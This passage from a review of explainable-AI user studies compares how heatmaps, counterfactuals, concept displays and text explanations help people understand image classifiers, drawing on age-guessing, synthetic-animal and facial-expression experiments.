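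Automated scores cannot replace user studies either. According to Müller, scores that measure faithfulness or overlap with the regions people consider important typically differ from the results of user tests. A method that scores well on a benchmark such as CLEVR-XAI may therefore be no more useful to people than one that scores badly.

### Guessing ages from photographs of faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people online to guess the ages of people in photographs. They chose this task because people and networks are both fairly good at it but often disagree. Each condition had about 83 participants, who made about ten guesses each. One group saw only the faces, while most of the others also saw a network's prediction. Some groups saw one of three kinds of heatmap with the prediction:

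- Good heatmaps came from the network that made the predictions. They mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose.
- Poor heatmaps came from a second network, trained on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter the older the person was. They often marked the background as well as the face.
- Random heatmaps marked blobs near the edge of the picture, whatever it showed.

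The predictions always came from the first network, so only the heatmaps differed between these groups. Chu and colleagues made the good and poor heatmaps with integrated gradients.

| What participants saw with the face | Average error in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Prediction | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Prediction and good heatmap | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Prediction and poor heatmap | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
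| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a cartoon robot | 8.0 | 7.6 to 8.5 |
| Range of the network's top three predictions | 8.0 | 7.4 to 8.5 |
| Good heatmap, no prediction | 9.7 | 9.2 to 10.3 |
| Written guide to important regions, no prediction | 9.4 | 8.9 to 10.0 |

The prediction clearly helped, but adding a heatmap made no significant difference. People who saw good heatmaps did no better than those who saw the prediction presented by a cartoon robot, which gives no information about how the network works. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between two groups, so it could easily have missed a half-year benefit.

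Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each guess was to the network's prediction. Moving closer to the prediction can make a guess less accurate. If a person is 50 and the network predicts 40, a participant who would have guessed 52 may guess 44 instead. The gap to the prediction shrinks from 12 years to 4, which counts as more trust, but the error grows from 2 years to 6.

Compared with showing people only the prediction, adding good heatmaps brought their guesses 0.4 years closer to it, while adding poor or random ones moved their guesses 0.5 years further away. None of these differences was significant. The interval for random heatmaps ran from 0.3 years closer to 1.5 years further away, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss of trust.

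Heatmaps also failed to protect people from bad predictions. When people tended to guess well and the network did badly, seeing the network's prediction increased people's error by 1.1 years, and adding a good heatmap did not change that increase.

Some participants noticed that the random heatmaps made no sense but used the predictions anyway. One wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was reasonable, because the predictions were as accurate as in the other groups. But it suggests that a strange heatmap may not warn users about a faulty network.

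On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the good heatmaps an average rating of 5.37, the poor ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. But the question combined how easy the explanations were to understand with how reasonable they seemed. A heatmap that marks a blank wall is easy to understand, so a high rating doesn't prove that people found it reasonable.

The good heatmaps may have helped so little partly because they showed only the size of the relevance, without its sign. A mark on the eyes didn't show whether the eyes raised or lowered the network's estimate. The written guide to which parts of the face usually mattered reduced participants' error by a significant 1.2 years, after adjustment for differences between participants and photographs. Good heatmaps without a prediction had no significant effect.

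Bad explanations can do more harm in other tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 people, who studied five examples and then predicted a classifier's answers on seven new images. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse. In one task, people could not tell two families of leaves apart by shape, so they had to rely on the explanations. Participants in the age study could largely ignore the heatmaps because they also saw a face and usually a prediction.

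### Finding biases in invented animals

The age study couldn't test whether people correctly identified what the network used, because nobody knew exactly what that was. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduced a program that renders images for such tests. The images show two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. Researchers can separately set the colour of the animal and the background, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture and position. They can also make any of these properties depend on the class.

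Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, used the program to plant two biases. They described leg position by a number from 0 to 1, with Peeky at the low end and Stretchy at the high end. Between 0.48 and 0.52, both animals were equally likely, so leg position did not help distinguish them. In this range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the network could use colour to help tell them apart. The second bias was in the shape of the blocks, which were mostly cubic for clear Peekies and mostly round for clear Stretchies. Shape added no information where the legs were ambiguous. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

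To find out what the trained network used, the researchers changed one property at a time and measured the effect on its score. They then asked 240 people which of five properties were relevant, and kept the answers of 192 after excluding those who had clearly misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Each participant saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
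- The counterfactual display had the same layout, but each row showed one animal changing as its score changed.
- The concept display showed example images with highlighted regions for patterns found automatically inside the network.

The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into an image. If $z = \varphi(x)$ are the features of image $x$ and the score is $w \cdot z + b$, the altered image is

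$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

and its score is higher by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. This avoids the need for a separate generator, which may have learned different correlations from the classifier.

The table shows how often changing each property reversed the network's prediction and how well the size and direction of the change predicted the change in score ($R^2$, from 0 to 1). The last three columns give the share of participants who answered correctly.

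| Property and correct answer | Predictions reversed | $R^2$ | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position, relevant | 41.7% | 0.93 | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Animal colour, relevant | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape, relevant | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background, irrelevant | 2.6% | 0.01 | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture, irrelevant | 2.3% to 3.6% | 0.00 | 70% | 71% | 32% |

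On average, people answered 81% of the questions correctly with the plain image grid and 84.5% with counterfactuals, which is not a significant difference. With concepts, they answered only 32% correctly. Calling every property relevant would have given 60%, so the concepts misled people. Several participants were confused because the display highlighted the whole animal, which could have meant that its colour, shape or posture was relevant. The study didn't test heatmaps, but they have the same problem when several features are in the same place.

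Although the grid and the counterfactuals had similar averages, 82% of people found the colour bias with counterfactuals, compared with 59% with the grid. Colour was the harder of the two planted biases to find, and with only two possible answers, 59% is not much better than guessing. The averages were similar mainly because more people using counterfactuals wrongly called the background relevant. Counterfactuals could still be the better choice for checking a classifier, since a false alarm may require only an extra test, while a missed bias may go into use. This comparison is less certain than the main result because the researchers had not planned the tests of individual properties in advance.

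The grid's 93% for block shape is also less impressive than it looks. Clear Peekies had cubic blocks in the dataset, so the "very certain" Peeky column would contain mostly cubes even if the network ignored shape. Like the plain difference that Goyal and colleagues criticised, the grid shows which properties correlate with the score, whether or not the network uses them. People got the right answer because the network did use shape a little.

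Counterfactuals misled some people about the background because its colour shifted slightly along each row. A second network, trained to measure image properties, put the average shift at 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 21 people who reported seeing a change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

Participants who called the background relevant were wrong according to the key, but changing the background did reverse 2.6% of predictions, not far below the 3.9% for shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. Participants could answer only "relevant" or "irrelevant", so they could not report an effect without a consistent direction.

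The size of a property's change in a counterfactual is also a poor guide to its importance. Block shape changed by 0.62 on average, almost as much as leg position (0.66), but changing leg position reversed about ten times as many predictions as changing block shape. A study that asked people to rank the properties by importance might therefore have found more errors.

Many people expected a relevant property to fit every image, so they dismissed colour after seeing a single blue Stretchy. Most of them missed the colour bias. People who looked for tendencies handled such exceptions better.

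### What faces and invented animals each leave out

Schuessler and colleagues designed the animals so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. They cite an earlier study with ordinary photographs in which some participants based their reasoning on specific horse-riding equipment that others knew less about. People also have expectations about faces, so a participant in the age study could decide that a heatmap on the eyes was sensible without learning anything about the network. Participants have no prior expectations about whether a Stretchy should be red, so a correct answer is more likely to come from the display.

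But people also rely on their expectations when they use explanations. A heatmap that marks a copyright tag is alarming only because the viewer knows that the tag shouldn't matter. Participants in the animal study had to decide whether the network used colour, but not whether it should. They also received a list of five properties to judge, so the study shows little about how well people find shortcuts that nobody suspects.

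Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on their synthetic animals would probably also do badly on natural images with overlapping features. It is less certain that a method that does well on the animals would do well on faces, because a face has far more properties that could change or overlap. Sixt and colleagues also gave participants three tutorial videos and tested their understanding, while Chu and colleagues provided only a short guide. Because the studies also measured different outcomes, we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the images.

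The question participants are asked can affect a study's results as much as the images do. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The dog classifier ratings collected by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues may therefore underestimate how many people noticed the spurious signals.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of facial expressions also find little benefit from heatmaps. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) divided 280 people into seven groups of 40. Each person saw 28 faces, half of which the network misclassified, then named the emotion and predicted the network's answer. LIME, SHAP and gradient maps did not significantly improve these predictions compared with no explanation. Short texts listing facial movements, such as "nose wrinkler" or "lips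 part", improved them, with or without a drawing of the movements.

The texts may have helped by revealing the answer. The network that produced them received the classifier's emotion scores as part of its input, so the listed movements could reflect the predicted emotion as well as the face. A participant who reads "nose wrinkler" can guess "disgust" without learning why the classifier chose it.

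Nahulanthran and colleagues also measured whether people expected the network to agree with them when it was right and to disagree when it was wrong. The texts and drawings improved these expectations, but LIME, SHAP and gradient maps did not. Stated trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the improvement.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaced heatmaps with simple line drawings of the features that support a prediction. In interviews, 19 people generally found heatmaps unhelpful without the photograph underneath. Another 176 people named the expression in various pictures, each shown for a fraction of a second. At 33 milliseconds, the sketches conveyed the network's answer better than the original photograph did.

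However, a plain outline of the face also beat the photograph at that speed, even though it was made from facial landmarks and contained no information about the classifier's reasoning. The test therefore measures how quickly a picture conveys an expression, which the researchers distinguish from understanding what the network would predict. The sketches had a further advantage because the method adjusts their lines to match the name of the predicted expression.

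These studies strengthen the evidence that heatmaps alone rarely help people understand face classifiers, but neither tested whether people could find a planted bias. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) used simulated users to correct a classifier and describes tests with real people as an important next step. Researchers could test whether people find a planted bias by using rendered faces like those of Büchner and colleagues. They could plant the bias as precisely as in Two4Two, while participants kept their ordinary expectations about faces.
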